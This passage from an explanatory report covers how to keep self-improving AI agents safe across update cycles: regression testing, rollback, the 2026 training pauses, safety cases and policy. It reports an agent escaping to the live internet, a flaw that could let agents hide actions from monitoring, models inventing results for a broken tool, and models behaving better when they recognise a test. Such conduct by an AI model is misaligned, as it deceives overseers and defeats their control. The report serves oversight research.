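Comparing each version only with the previous one can let small declines add up. Suppose an agent passes 98% of its safety tests, and the rule allows a drop of one percentage point per cycle. After ten cycles it may pass only 88%, with six times as many failures, although every update obeyed the rule. Evaluators must therefore also compare each version with the original and limit the total drop.

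Declines are also easier to detect by comparing the agent with the original than with the version from the previous cycle, because small declines like those in the Absolute-Zero models add up over successive cycles. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 98% to 97% at the usual level of statistical significance, a developer needs roughly 3,800 tests of each version. Detecting a drop from 98% to 88% takes only about 100 of each. Running the same tests on both versions can reduce these numbers.

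The tests also have to resemble the agent's real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed, during limited internal use, in ways that its tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. It concludes that test attempts should be similar in kind and length to real ones. Tests built from observed failures can catch only failures like those that have already happened.

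Testing refusals alone is also too narrow. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks that required a broken tool. With a memory of earlier plans, GPT-4.1 invented a result in 70.0% of cases, up from 60.0%, and Qwen3-Coder did so in 73.3%, up from 63.3%. The increase is three cases for each model, so it may be chance, but a test made up of harmful requests would not have detected it. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. In its September guidelines, OpenAI suggests measuring how often this happens and blocking progress if the rate passes a set threshold.

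### Returning to an earlier version

If a new version turns out to be harmful, the developer can restore an earlier one if a copy was kept. The copy has to include everything the agent can change: its weights, notes, tools and workflow. Restoring only the notes would not be enough for an agent such as RetroAgent, whose lessons also influence its weights. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent log of every self-modification and labeling each version that has passed safety tests. Without these labels, there may be no obvious version to restore when safety has declined slowly.

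Restoring an earlier version of the agent can't undo an email, a purchase or an attack on someone else's server. It also leaves the cause in place, so another cycle with the same records and evaluator may produce the same behaviour. After the September incident, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved. It planned to start a new run with additional measures to keep the model within its task, according to Qianlong.

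### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after these incidents. The table gives the status of each pause.

| What the company paused | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of the model for long tasks | Restored in limited form by 20 July |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Ended on 28 August |
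| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Ended on 1 October, after 11 days |
| Anthropic: some training environments and non-essential training | End date unclear |

The August date comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Although the September pause has ended, outsiders have not confirmed that the systems are now secure. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

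Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, describes a pause of several weeks in higher-risk training environments. At the end of September, Qianlong still listed a freeze on some environments but gave no end date.

### Safety cases and public oversight

OpenAI wants developers to work towards *safety cases* for training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries developed the practice. A safety case for a training run has to show that the next stage of training is safe enough to begin or continue.

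In a safety case, a developer might claim that an agent's next practice cycle can't cause serious harm outside the test environment. That claim could depend on evidence that the seal has survived attacks, that the monitors detect escapes, and that staff can stop the agent in time. A safety case written before the first cycle may become invalid after the second, because the agent may have become capable enough to break a seal that held it before.

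OpenAI already had a safety case when its agent reached the internet in September. According to the company's report, quoted by Business Standard, the safety case assumed that the model had no route to the live internet and that the monitors would catch any attempt that got through. The first assumption was false. Writing it down made it easy to identify what had failed, but did not lead anyone to find the gap beforehand.

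The September guidelines call safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledge that these are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model. By November, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release, and considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

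RAND, a US research organisation, treats the problem as one for governments. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose policy options meant to work across a range of plausible paths of AI development. They find no systematic reporting on how much AI research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. They also warn that AI research agents already have the access of a company insider, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence the systems it helps to build.

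CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise finds that the public learns about automated AI research almost entirely through patchy, voluntary disclosures. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. It also wants the centre to write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability.

### Cost, speed and enforcement

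The checks are expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used for the model activity it monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes this too broadly, as a 20% increase in computing during development, but reasonably raises the concern that such costs favour large companies. OpenAI has told the press that it won't pass the costs directly on to customers.

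Checks can also cancel some of the savings from practising. In the earlier break-even example, a better search policy saved $600 per task. If the policy changed after every task and each version had to pass 300 safety tests at $1 each, testing would cost $300 per task, half of that saving. A developer could test less often, but a harmful version might then run for longer before anyone noticed.

OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow down its releases, and Help Net Security reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays in research. A company that accepts such delays may fall behind one that doesn't, which is an argument for rules that apply to every company. But a rule for agents that change themselves is hard to enforce. An inspector who approves one version knows little about the next, and would need access to the records, the evaluator and the stored versions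 to see what changed.

Governments don't yet collect much of this information. According to CSET, the recently enacted transparency laws for frontier AI do not focus on signs of automated AI research. OpenAI is mainly responsible for its own safety reviews, which a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees. OpenAI's rules don't bind a small company that downloads an open model and lets it practise on its own records.
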